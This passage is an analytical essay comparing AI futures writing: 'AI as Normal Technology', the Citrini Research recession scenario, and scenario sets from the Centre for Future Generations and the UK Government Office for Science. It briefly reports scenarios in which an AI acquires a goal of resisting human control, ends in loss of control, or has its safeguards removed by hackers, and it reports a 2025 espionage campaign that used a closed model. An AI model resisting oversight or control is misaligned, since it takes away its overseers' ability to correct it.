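Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They reject the idea that a person should approve every decision, because such approval either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a cheaper, less safe method. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and they trust the market to reward these because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But if competition eliminates one costly form of oversight, it could eliminate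 others. They also describe how competition failed to make social media companies careful, because the harm was hard to trace to the product. The essay only partly meets the criterion of internal consistency, because it doesn't explain why most uses of AI would be more like aviation than like social media.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want to put most defences where people use AI, not inside the models. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. The alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They think nonproliferation would be nearly impossible to enforce,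 because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. It would also make many products depend on a few models, so that one flaw could affect all of them.

Most of their proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in any future. They acknowledge that the proposals to encourage open models are an exception. Encouraging open models spreads power if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to control.

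Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The case for resilience therefore rests on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, whereas *AI 2040* treats advanced chips as one. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that public models trail the best ones by only a few months. This is a good argument against restricting current models but a weaker one against controlling the chips needed for future models.

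The break-ins of 2026 are also awkward for their view that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, because they happened during testing.

### Is it a scenario, and could it be wrong?

*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't tell a story, so it fails the third of Spaniol and Rowland's questions. It describes itself as a worldview, and its authors reject the demand for anything more specific. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they say the *AI 2027* team often asks them what 2027 will look like, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. They think scenario forecasts are meaningful only to people who share the other side's assumptions. Yet the original essay claims to describe the median outcome, so it is a forecast, though it gives no numbers.

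The guide calls the thesis "almost tautological" and says a new breakthrough is no reason to doubt it, because the thesis is about how slowly breakthroughs take effect. The thesis is also partly a recommendation, so if AI spread rapidly through hospitals because governments failed to regulate it, Narayanan and Kapoor could say the world had ignored their advice rather than that they had been wrong.

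The essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence could refute both predictions. The essay bases the first on the claims that much of the future is unpredictable and that skilled people are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only barely. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reports that a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. If people are close to the limit, the bots should stop improving at about this level. If the bots pull clearly ahead on political questions in 2027, the prediction will have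 failed.

The *AI 2027* team thinks such limits will soon be irrelevant. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as the main disagreement and expects this self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. The two teams then set out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

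Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply. Until then, people who lose one task to AI can probably move to another. Both also accept that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

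The joint essay also states most clearly what would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, that view will have failed or stopped being useful. This makes the view testable, but by the time the result is known, it will be too late to prepare.

Some of what the two teams agreed on no longer holds. Both expected that even in early 2029, AI would be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The teams had also agreed that strong AGI was unlikely before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

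Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position less. In their 2025 guide, they said that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, although they conceded in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended ones. Mathematical proofs can be checked, so the recent results are compatible with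 their view.

*AI as Normal Technology* partly meets the criterion of explicit uncertainty. It says which policies would backfire if AI turned out not to be a normal technology, and it advises governments to be ready to change course, but it doesn't say what should prompt a change. It meets the criterion of traceability because readers can follow the argument stage by stage and check its sources.

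### The spiral

Citrini Research wrote its essay as an investor memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak. Citrini Research calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

The trouble begins with business software. In late 2025, new coding tools let a competent developer copy the core of an expensive product in weeks, so customers demand discounts. The software company ServiceNow charges its clients by the number of users. When they cut 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences, and ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. The same thing then happens wherever companies employ many office workers:

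1. AI becomes better and cheaper.
2. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI.
3. The people they lay off spend less. Many take lower-paid jobs, which pushes down wages there, and people who still have good jobs save more because they fear they will be next.
4. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue.
5. To protect their profits, these companies replace more workers with AI, which pays for further improvements and starts the cycle again.

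The damage then reaches the financial system. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer service software, breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers provide much of the money for such loans, using the savings of ordinary people. Markets crash in November. By mid-2028 investors doubt that even people with excellent credit will repay their mortgages, because they no longer earn the salaries they had when they borrowed.

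Citrini Research says the spiral has "no natural brake", but whether that is true depends on a number it never estimates. Suppose that every 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause 50 more. The total is then

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200

If the first round is 100 layoffs and each later round is 90% as large as the one before, the total is 1,000. The spiral continues indefinitely only if each round is at least as large as the last. Improvements in AI could still start new rounds of layoffs every year, but those rounds would result from the improvements rather than from earlier layoffs.

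### Where the savings go

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal blaming the essay's conclusions on ignorance of basic macroeconomics. Citrini Research describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. In those accounts, however, all output is somebody's income, so the money that companies save by paying workers less becomes income for someone else.

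In the essay's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, and the other half becomes higher profits or lower prices. Demand falls only to the extent that the people who receive this money spend less of it than the workers did.

On the essay's figures, the share of American output that goes to labour falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. If workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and the new recipients spend 50 cents, demand falls by

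10% × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4% of GDP

That would mean a serious recession. If the owners instead spend 80 cents of each dollar, the fall is only 1%. Both spending rates are invented, but whether there is a crisis depends on which is closer to the truth. The essay doesn't discuss this beyond the remark that machines buy nothing.

The essay also leaves out what consumers gain. In the story, AI shopping agents find cheaper insurance, avoid card fees and cut the commission paid to a home buyer's agent from at least 2.5% to under 1%, which would save at least $7,500 on a $500,000 house. These savings appear only as losses to insurers, banks and estate agents.

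Two of its other numbers are inconsistent. It says an AI agent can do the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. At that price, replacing $30 million worth of product managers would cost about $400,000 a year, but the company in the example spends an extra $15 million on AI, roughly 37 times as much. Prices could fall between the two dates, but then it is less clear who pays for the enormous data centres that companies in the story still build in 2027. The essay only partly meets the criterion of internal consistency, because its story depends on AI being almost free as a replacement for workers but expensive as a source of revenue.

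Citrini Research anticipated two objections. One is that new technology has always created new jobs. Citrini replies that those jobs all needed people, whereas AI is also improving at the work that displaced people would move to, including the management of AI. This reply contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to do that work. It also means that the crisis requires both fast adoption and something close to strong AGI by 2027.

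The other objection is that a recession would stop companies from investing in AI. The essay's answer is that companies buy AI instead of labour, so their AI budgets can grow while their total spending shrinks. This is a good answer, and it explains why companies in trouble might automate faster than healthy ones.

### What governments would do

Governments can replace lost demand by sending people money. If households spent 90 cents of every dollar they received, the American government would have to give them about 4.4% of GDP to offset a fall in demand of 4% of GDP. The Citrini essay itself notes that the government accepted deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic. The new transfers would be possible but difficult, because they would add to existing deficits while tax revenue was falling.

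In the story, politicians are still arguing about two proposals in June 2028, a year after the recession began. One would fund payments to displaced workers through borrowing and a tax on AI computing. The other would give the public a share of the returns from AI. The right calls the transfers Marxism, and the left fears that AI companies will write the tax rules for their own benefit. The essay only partly meets the criterion of plausibility. These disagreements are believable, but the essay doesn't explain why politicians have done so little when a presidential election is five months away and the unemployed include many of the country's most influential voters.

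The essay is more convincing when it says that lower interest rates can't make office workers' skills valuable again. Government cheques couldn't do so either, and people who relied on them would have an income but little economic leverage, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The essay treats this lasting problem and the collapse in spending as one crisis, although governments know much more about dealing with the second.

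Its criterion of explicit uncertainty is partly met. The essay says it is unclear whether governments will act before the mortgage market cracks, and estimates that share prices would fall by 57% from their peak if they didn't. It never describes what would happen if they acted in time or if companies adopted AI more slowly. Traceability is also partly met, because the chain of causes is easy to follow but many numbers have no visible origin. For example, the essay says that office workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending and that losing 2% of their jobs would reduce such spending by 3–4%. If the people who lost those jobs were typical office workers and stopped all discretionary spending, it would fall by only

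2% × 75% = 1.5%

The rest would have to come from above-average earners losing their jobs and from frightened people who still have theirs. The essay mentions both, but not how much each contributes.

### What the 2026 data can tell us

By mid-2026, unemployment in the United States was below 5% and economic growth was average. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Thompson took these figures as support for the slow account, and Narayanan and Kapoor note his view with approval. But the figures are only weak evidence against the Citrini story, in which unemployment doesn't rise sharply until 2027.

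Productivity is a better test because in the story it is booming by October 2026, with output per hour rising faster than at any time since the 1950s. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The economy is therefore behind the story's schedule at the first step, in which AI replaces workers without reducing output. This is weak evidence about the later steps, since productivity figures are noisy and the mechanism could be right even if it starts a year or two late.

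Furman also estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures are weak evidence about adoption, because they measure spending on AI and investors' gains from it, not how much work AI does. They are more relevant to where the savings go. The stock market's contribution suggests that owners do spend part of their gains. But most of the money for data centres goes on imports, which fits the Citrini story, in which Taiwan and South Korea prosper while American consumers struggle.

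Call centres should be among the first workplaces to change, since chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. At a little under 2% a year, it looks much more like gradual adoption than sudden displacement, but it reverses more than a decade of growth and could speed up.

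Revelio Labs also found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This resembles the third step of the spiral on a small scale, but it doesn't show that AI caused the moves or that the lower pay reduced total spending. In the Philippines, the industry's own association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

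So far, the data suggest that adoption is slow. They can't yet show whether it would stay slow if AI became as capable as the Citrini story assumes, and the two essays disagree most on this question.

### Whom the essays challenge

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote partly for policymakers who had come to think of AI as an approaching superintelligence. They give those readers a good reason to stop treating every gain in capability as an immediate change in the world. But they dismiss superintelligence as incoherent and deliberately don't answer the arguments for it one by one. The essay therefore partly meets the criterion of challenge for this audience.

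"AI as Normal Technology" does not meet the criterion for business readers. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their guide that people responsible for AI strategy in various industries already shared their view but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype, and that the essay "backed up their intuitions". A legal review on Jotwell praises the title as a potential catchphrase for disaffected legal scholars and policy experts, who presumably also agreed with the essay already.

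The Citrini essay meets the criterion for investors. When it appeared, American share prices were near their all-time high, and a common worry was that AI would disappoint. The essay supposes that AI exceeds every expectation and that its success ruins investors. An office worker who already expected to lose their job to AI would find the story much less surprising.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay may have contributed to that week's fall in share prices. This is some evidence that the essay unsettled readers, but markets had already gone through several AI scares in the previous year. Traders may also have sold because they expected others to believe the story, even if they did not believe it themselves.

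## Scenario sets built with formal methods

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forwards, one period at a time. Foresight teams often start instead by listing open questions about the future. They combine the possible answers and write scenarios only for the combinations that seem worth the effort.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios developed this way for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. British civil servants used a similar method for the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) and later rewrote that set as *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, published AI scenarios about national security in 2025. Three CIGI researchers also advised the Brussels team, so the two projects are not fully independent.

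### Listing and combining the unknowns

In morphological analysis, a team lists the main uncertainties, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination of those values and discards any combination whose values conflict. The method can handle many more uncertainties than the two used in the standard routine of intuitive logics, and it makes the team consider combinations that nobody would have thought to write about. The drawback is that every additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations.

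The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI. It kept nine, aiming for parameters as independent of each other as possible and in the middle of the causal chain.

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does common work tasks of more than five steps by itself |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up AI research at least threefold |
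| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can't judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
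| US–China race | Both governments have launched huge projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict advanced AI by a binding agreement |

The Centre set other parameters aside because it saw them as causes of these nine (such as a disruption of Taiwan's chip industry) or as consequences (such as job loss). It says it gives the full list of 25, but its tables contain only 22.

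### 210 combinations out of 512

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions.

| Discarded combination | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable |
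| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no safety agreement | Both can't be true without an agreement |
| Powerful open models and no guardrails | Stories about misuse are more useful to policymakers |
| A US–China race and no automated research | AI would not become a national security priority without the gains from automated research |

Anyone can count what is left. Automated research, alignment and the race have eight combinations between them, and the first and fourth exclusions leave five. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement also have eight, of which seven remain. Open models and guardrails have four, of which three remain. No exclusion affects useful agents, so both values survive:

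5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

The four exclusions therefore remove 302 combinations, or 59%. The Centre doesn't say whether these are all of its exclusions or only examples. If it applied others, fewer than 210 combinations remained.

The team probably should have excluded more scenarios. In 84 of the 210, AI triples the speed of AI research but can't reliably complete an ordinary six-step work task. In 48, the United States and China race for a decisive advantage while a binding agreement restricts the technology they are racing to build. Both situations are stranger than some of the scenarios the team excluded, though neither is strictly impossible, since AI improves unevenly and governments break agreements. Excluding them would leave only 102 scenarios.

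### What the exclusions exclude

Only the second exclusion is based on a claimed contradiction. The first and third are based on relevance, and the fourth on a judgement about plausibility. The Centre is open about using all three grounds, and a team writing for policymakers has to leave something out. But a reader who sees 512 combinations reduced to a handful could easily assume that the rest were impossible.

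The first exclusion rules out worlds that lack both automated research and scalable alignment, so somebody has solved alignment in every remaining world without automated research. The team presumably meant that the story in such a world would be the same whether or not alignment was solved. Merging the two cases would have given the same count of 210 without implying that a slowdown in AI comes with a solution to its hardest safety problem.

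The Centre defines a narrow US lead as less than one year in its table, but as at least one year in its explanation of the second exclusion. Under the definition in the explanation, there is no conflict, because an American company a year ahead of everyone would satisfy both conditions. Under the definition in the table, the exclusion nearly works, because an American front-runner can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. But a Chinese front-runner could be a year ahead of everyone, and the exclusion removes that future too. The problem arises because two of the nine supposedly independent parameters measure overlapping gaps. A single question about who leads, and by how much, would have avoided it.

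The third exclusion appears to be coded backwards. The Centre says it left out worlds with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, because it wanted to study misuse. The code it prints instead removes worlds with open models and no guardrails, where misuse is most likely. Reversing the code would still keep three of the four combinations, so the total would stay the same, but the remaining futures would be different. Even the corrected code would match the Centre's explanation poorly, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools and doesn't measure whether anyone misuses an open model.

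At least one discarded combination, with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, describes the world in late 2026, and it already did when the Centre published its scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science, nobody knows how to ensure that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. As far as outsiders can tell, AI has not tripled the speed of AI research either. The top of METR's November range for Anthropic was a threefold speed-up in total, and AI was responsible for only part of it. The Centre could answer that its parameters describe where a future ends up, but the world would end up with this combination if progress stalled next year.

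The case against a US–China race without automated research has also weakened. The Centre discarded this combination because it thought AI would not become a national security priority so early, but the Government Office for Science reports that nations across the world increasingly treat it as one. This doesn't prove that the combination has occurred, because the Centre's definition of a race requires two very large government projects whose purpose is to win a decisive advantage.

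The third combination is harder to judge. According to the same Office, open models now follow closed ones of similar ability by about three months. No known misuse has come near the Centre's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. This resembles the world the Centre chose not to write about, but whether it qualifies depends on how much computing power went into the open models, because "powerful" is defined by computing power, not ability.

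### From combinations to stories

The four exclusions account for less of the narrowing than the next step, in which the team sorted the remaining 210 combinations into about ten types. The team asked which were "must-have" scenarios and whether changing one parameter would alter the lessons for policymakers. This reduction of about 95% rests on discussion within the team. The Centre for Future Generations doesn't publish which combinations belong to which type. For a typical arms race, it prints "parameters = …" and leaves the rest of the code blank.

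Several stories began the same way, so the team grouped them and gave them a shared opening. This produced five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs into technical limits and a shortage of money | *A Bright Winter*, *Decentralised Mayhem* |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable but supervised agents | *The Agent Economy*, *Silicon Blackmail* |
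| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | *Licensed Utopia*, *Unstable Pause* |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | *Hot War*, *Multipolar World* |
| Take-off | AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent | *The Cognitive Revolution*, *Loss of Control* |

The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Outside advisers suggested that the rivalry might instead last for years without a war, so *Arms Race* gained its second ending. This improvement came from conversation, not from the table of combinations. The advisers included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* and Tom Davidson, who criticised Plan A and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their involvement probably made the stories better informed, but it also means that the set isn't an independent check on the single narratives.

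The procedure didn't prevent a contradiction in *Plateau*. Özcan and colleagues begin the scenario with a paragraph assuming that AI hits a hard ceiling and that truly autonomous systems remain out of reach. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes one last attempt with five times the computing power of any public model. The attempt disappoints in *A Bright Winter*, but in *Decentralised Mayhem* it succeeds, and the new system works reliably over long periods. This second ending needs the breakthrough that the opening assumptions rule out. No filter on parameters would have caught the contradiction, because it is between those assumptions and a later event. The set partly meets the criterion of internal consistency.

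### A stricter test of consistency

Morphological analysis usually tests whether two values can exist together. Cross-impact balance analysis, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, tests whether the rest of the scenario would tend to produce each value. Neither the Centre nor the British team reports using it.

Analysts score how strongly each value of one uncertainty encourages or discourages each value of the others, often from −3 to +3. For example, three uncertainties might be AI progress (fast or slow), the security of AI systems (strong or weak) and international cooperation (high or low). The scores here are illustrative, but most of their signs follow relationships that the Government Office for Science describes.

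| Effect of | on fast progress | on strong security | on high cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | −2 | −2 |
| Slow progress | | +1 | +1 |
| Strong security | 0 | | 0 |
| Weak security | 0 | | +1 |
| High cooperation | −1 | +3 | |
| Low cooperation | +2 | −2 | |

To test a combination, add up the scores in each column for the values it contains. A positive total favours the value at the top of the column, and a negative total favours its opposite. Take a hopeful future with fast progress, strong security and high cooperation:

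progress: 0 − 1 = −1, which favours slow progress

security: −2 + 3 = +1, which favours strong security

cooperation: −2 + 0 = −2, which favours low cooperation

No two of these values exclude each other, so the scenario would pass an ordinary pairwise check. It fails the stricter test because its own conditions work against two of its three values. An author who wanted to use it would have to add something that keeps progress fast and governments cooperative.

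For the combination of fast progress, weak security and low cooperation, the totals are +2, −4 and −1. Each total favours the value in the scenario, so the combination is self-consistent. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other self-consistent one is its exact opposite.

That result depends on guesses, and changing one of them can remove the dangerous future from the set. Suppose analysts decide that weak security frightens governments into cooperating, and raise the score for that effect from +1 to +3. The cooperation total for the dangerous future becomes −2 + 3 = +1, which favours high cooperation, so that future no longer passes. Only the future with slow progress, strong security and high cooperation remains. Analysts therefore need to vary their scores and check which results stay the same.

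A consistent combination may still make a bad story, because the matrix does not represent time. It shows that a peaceful future would be stable once it existed, but not how the world would get there. If the world starts with fast progress, weak security and low cooperation, somebody has to begin cooperating while conditions discourage it. In *AI 2040*, an American election brings this about. The matrix also adds up influences as though each worked separately, but a frightening accident might lead to cooperation only between countries that are about evenly matched. An author can also choose a consistent combination and then write an event that contradicts it, as happens in *Plateau*.

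### The British scenarios

An October 2023 paper by the Government Office for Science considered futures for AI up to 2030. Officials developed the full set of scenarios quickly around the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. It is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed. The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five critical ones: the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team then tested the outcomes against each other, which left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

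In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, open-source developers release powerful agents that nobody can control. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, narrower systems from big companies replace workers. *AI "Wild West"* has many moderately capable systems and a lot of crime. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, a company releases a system close to AGI that nobody can fully test. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slow and investors leave.

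The June 2026 edition separates worker displacement from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty, where 1 is the lowest outcome the team considers plausible by 2030 and 5 is the highest.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
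| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The British scenarios *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* show why the new uncertainty is useful. AI is equally capable in both. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and wages rise. In the second, companies replace their office workers, and only half of those workers find new jobs. The Centre for Future Generations did not include job loss among its nine parameters because it expected job loss to depend largely on how autonomous AI is. The British scenarios are a good argument against that choice, since the same technology leads to two very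 different economies.

The new edition also no longer has a scenario to help a minister decide what to do about a superhuman system that seems to work properly. The 2023 set included one, with extremely capable AI and a safety score of 4, where the danger was that nobody could be sure the tests meant anything. The team merged it with *Unpredictable Advanced AI* to make *Take-Off*, which scores 1 for security. As a result, in every remaining future with extremely capable AI, the AI is misaligned and countries are racing.

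One scenario, *Augmented Growth*, conflicts with the rules of the set. The team assumed no policy intervention by the British government, so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. But in this scenario, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, have agreed on international safety standards. Unless Britain joined the agreement without doing anything, the scenario already contains British policy, so the set only partly meets the criterion of internal consistency.

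### The British scenarios and events to late 2026

The Government Office for Science included turning points for 2025 in each of its 2023 scenarios. Officials wrote them to make the scenarios believable, not to predict events, but they offer a rare chance to check which scenarios early events resembled. Most of the evidence for this comparison comes from the Office's own 2026 edition.

| 2023 scenario | A turning point for 2025 | What happened |
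|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A chip shortage pushes open-source researchers to use less computing power | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that cost far less to train than Western ones |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres makes developers turn to narrow systems | General-purpose systems kept improving and began to act as agents |
| AI "Wild West" | Competitively priced AI from authoritarian states spreads abroad | China became the leader in open models |
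| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A technical breakthrough ends doubts about further progress | Models that reason before they answer brought large gains |
| AI Disappoints | Investors flee and many start-ups fail | Outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200% |

*AI Disappoints* and the scenario about a turn to narrow systems were both wrong from their first step. The other three scenarios each got something right. 2025 combined the cheap Chinese models of one scenario with the rapid progress of another, and the Office had warned that such a mixture might occur. That warning is sensible advice to planners, but it also makes the set hard to criticise, because almost any outcome is a mixture of five such different futures.

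The set did not emphasise the kind of misuse seen in the best-known case of 2025. In *AI "Wild West"*, criminals use open models with special add-ons from the dark web. The 2025 case was a Chinese espionage campaign in which the attackers used a closed model from Anthropic, and AI did 80–90% of the work.

Capability has moved faster than the stories. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, a system that can work on one task for days or weeks appears shortly before 2030. METR's time horizon for software tasks had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, up from about four minutes in March 2024. The 2026 edition reports that increase but also says that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, four minutes would have grown in 23 months to

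4 × 2^(23/7) ≈ 39 minutes

The seven-month figure covers many kinds of task, so the two numbers don't strictly contradict each other. But an official who planned with the slower figure would have been badly wrong about software.

Recent events also make the AI capability described in two of the new scenarios, *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, look too low overall. Both have the lowest capability score, at which AI supports scientific discoveries but can't achieve breakthroughs by itself, even in 2030. Four months after publication, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. In mathematics, at least, AI is now above the level that the Office treated as the minimum for the end of the decade. Progress could still stall in work that is harder to check, and slow adoption remains quite possible.

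*Plateau* has been less accurate. In this scenario by Özcan and colleagues, progress flattens by late 2026 because there is too little data and money to train larger models. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up instead. The assumption was reasonable in April 2025, when the team stopped updating its work, so this counts against the accuracy of the scenario's dates but not its plausibility.

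### What the sets gain and lose

Both sets meet the criterion of differentiation. Their futures differ in who controls AI, whether it replaces workers and whether governments cooperate, not just in how fast AI advances. The two endings of *AI 2027* are far more alike. Both also meet the criterion of explicit uncertainty, since each names its critical uncertainties and shows what follows when they turn out differently.

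Both sets only partly meet the criterion of traceability, and their formal procedures help less than one might expect. The Centre's exclusions are specific enough to check, but the main reduction happened in discussions that readers can't follow. The British team explains the evidence for each uncertainty at length, but its account of the method doesn't identify the 19 combinations the team rejected in 2023. The 2026 edition describes no new round of elimination, although a sixth uncertainty raises the number of combinations to 64. An annex also gives *Slow Burn* a score of 2 for access, while the scenario itself gives 3. Readers can often learn more about an individual number, such as a date or a quantity of chips, from the notes to *AI 2027* than from either set.

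The loss of detail is greatest in the British set. The 2026 scenarios mainly describe the world in 2030 and no longer include the turning points that made it possible to check the earlier set. During training, an AI system in *Take-Off* picked up a goal of resisting human control, but the story doesn't explain which part of the training produced it. *AI 2027* spends pages on that question. The British set therefore only partly meets the criterion of plausibility. The Centre's year-by-year stories meet it, because the companies and governments in them have reasons for what they do. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, for instance, European governments refuse to restrict open models because public services rely on them to keep sensitive data safe.

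That story also challenges its readers. A European official who sees open models as a safe route to independence from American companies learns how hackers could remove a model's safeguards after its release, when nobody can take the model back. *Transformation Economy* challenges British officials. The Government Office for Science itself expects AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth. In this scenario productivity soars, but British growth suffers because the profits go abroad and unemployed people spend less. Both sets meet the criterion of challenge for these readers.

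The Centre for Future Generations weakens its case by claiming too much. Its press release is titled *Business as usual AI future is impossible warns new scenario analysis*, and *The future of AI* calls futures without disruption unlikely. A scenario set that assigns no probabilities can't support either claim, especially since the Centre discarded some futures for being less relevant to policy. One of the scenarios, *A Bright Winter*, even comes close to business as usual, because by 2029 people have had time to adapt and regard AI as just another tool.

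### Use by governments

The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the new edition. This shows that the scenarios reached officials. Few AI narratives have such evidence, although here it comes from the organisation that produced the scenarios. There seems to be no comparable account for the Centre's set.

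The one detailed example is from the Department of Health and Social Care, whose officials extended three of the five scenarios, *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, further into the future. They asked clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector in interviews whether the results were believable, then revised the scenarios. This is better practice than usual, since most pandemic scenarios were written without consulting the people affected.

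The department also treated highly capable AI as a certainty, reasoning that its real question was how the health system would use it. It therefore dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. Events since then suggest that the assumption was sound, but those scenarios would have done the most to challenge a department that already expected advanced AI. Officials can't remove futures from a single story in this way, though they can ignore the story altogether. The case study describes how the department adapted and tested the scenarios, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

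## Whether scenarios change their readers' minds

A text's intended readers may go on believing something even after it gives them good reason to doubt it, so only evidence from readers can show whether their minds changed. A story can also change people's minds for a bad reason, because vivid detail makes an event seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

### How a story makes its ending seem likely

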